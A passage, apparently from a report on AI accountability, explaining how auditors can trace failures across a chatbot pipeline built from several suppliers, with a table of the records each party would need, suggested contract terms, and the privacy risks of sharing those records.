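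Audits of single components can easily miss a failure that starts in one stage and shows up in a later one. Neumann and Singh found that audits of whole applications may notice the failure but not its cause, because such audits concentrate on the final output and often treat everything inside the application as a black box. Public weights don't solve this, because the software around the model may still be closed.

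To find out why the employee's remark led to a formal report, an auditor would need different information from each party:

| Party | What the auditor would need |
|---|---|
| Operator of the database | The original message, the messages added to it, and the rule for choosing them |
| Supplier of the crisis detector | The exact text received, the score and threshold, and test results for messages with added history |
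| Company running the chatbot | The path the request took, and what happens when the detector gives no answer |
| Provider of the language model | The full prompt, the model version and the unedited reply |

All the records would need a shared case number so that the auditor could match them. Agents that choose their own tools also need a log of the services they used, since nobody can list those services in advance.

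Written contracts between suppliers could prevent some of these failures. If the detector's supplier has tested it only on single messages, the supplier should state that in the contract. The chatbot's operator would then have to send single messages or arrange a test with the added history. The contract should also specify who must act when an assumption fails, since otherwise each supplier can leave the problem to someone else.

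Sharing all this information has risks. Neumann and Singh warn that revealing safety instructions could help attackers get around them, and suggest selective disclosure. In the workplace example, the records would also contain employees' private messages. An auditor could avoid much of this exposure by sending invented messages through the live system and asking each supplier only for its records of those messages.
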